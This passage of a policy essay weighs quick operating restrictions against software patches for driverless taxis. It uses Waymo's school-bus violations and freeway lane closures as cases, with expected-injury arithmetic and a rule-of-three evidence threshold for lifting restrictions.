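A restriction has two advantages over a patch. The company can impose it within hours, before anyone knows the cause, and it is unlikely to introduce a new software fault. But it works only if someone can specify the dangerous condition in advance. Waymo can use a weather forecast to avoid floods and a map to avoid freeways, and Zoox could keep its cars off roads above 40 mph after the Las Vegas crash, but smoke from a burning building isn't on any map until someone reports it. California's new rules help a little, because they let local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars and require any already inside to leave.

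Overly broad restrictions can also lead to deaths. Suppose a fleet meets 5,000 stopped school buses a week and wrongly passes five, and one in 1,000 of those wrongful passes injures a child, for an expected 0.005 injuries a week. Banning the fleet during school hours would remove 500,000 miles of robotaxi driving a week. If half of those miles carried no passenger, human drivers would replace the other 250,000. Waymo's published comparison gives injury-crash rates of about 3.8 per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for Waymo's cars. At those rates, the ban would cause roughly 0.6 extra injury crashes a week. About one in eight wrongful passes would have to injure a child for the ban to prevent as many injuries as it caused.

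This calculation supports Waymo's refusal to suspend service, but not its decision to continue without changes. The district knows where and when its buses stop. If each car drove an extra half mile to avoid a stopped bus, each week the fleet would cover 2,500 more miles and have about 0.002 more injury crashes. That is less than half the harm the detours would prevent, and a child hit by a car is likely to be hurt worse than the average crash victim. Waymo could have tried detours in October, as soon as its engineers noticed the rise in violations.

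Restricting the cars is easier to justify on freeways, because most city trips have a slower route on surface streets, where Waymo's safety record is strongest, and a car that enters a closed lane at speed could kill several road workers. The restrictions were right both times, and the mistake in June was probably lifting the restriction on too little evidence.

A patch should come first when nobody can foresee the condition, or when the correct behaviour is simple enough to write as a fixed rule. The November school-bus update was partly such a rule, because it stopped the software from prioritising clearing the way over staying stopped. The rule holds even when the software wrongly predicts the bus's movements. It still needs a staged release, because a rule that keeps a car stationary could leave it blocking an ambulance.

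A company can decide in advance how much evidence it needs before it lifts a restriction. Suppose the cars had entered one in every 200 closures. By the rule of three, they would have to handle 600 closures in a row correctly to show that the new software was any better, and 6,000 to show that it was ten times better. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, so it can collect those cases while the staff stop cars from entering closed lanes. Simulation can supply many more cases, as long as it includes the closures that confused the cars in November.
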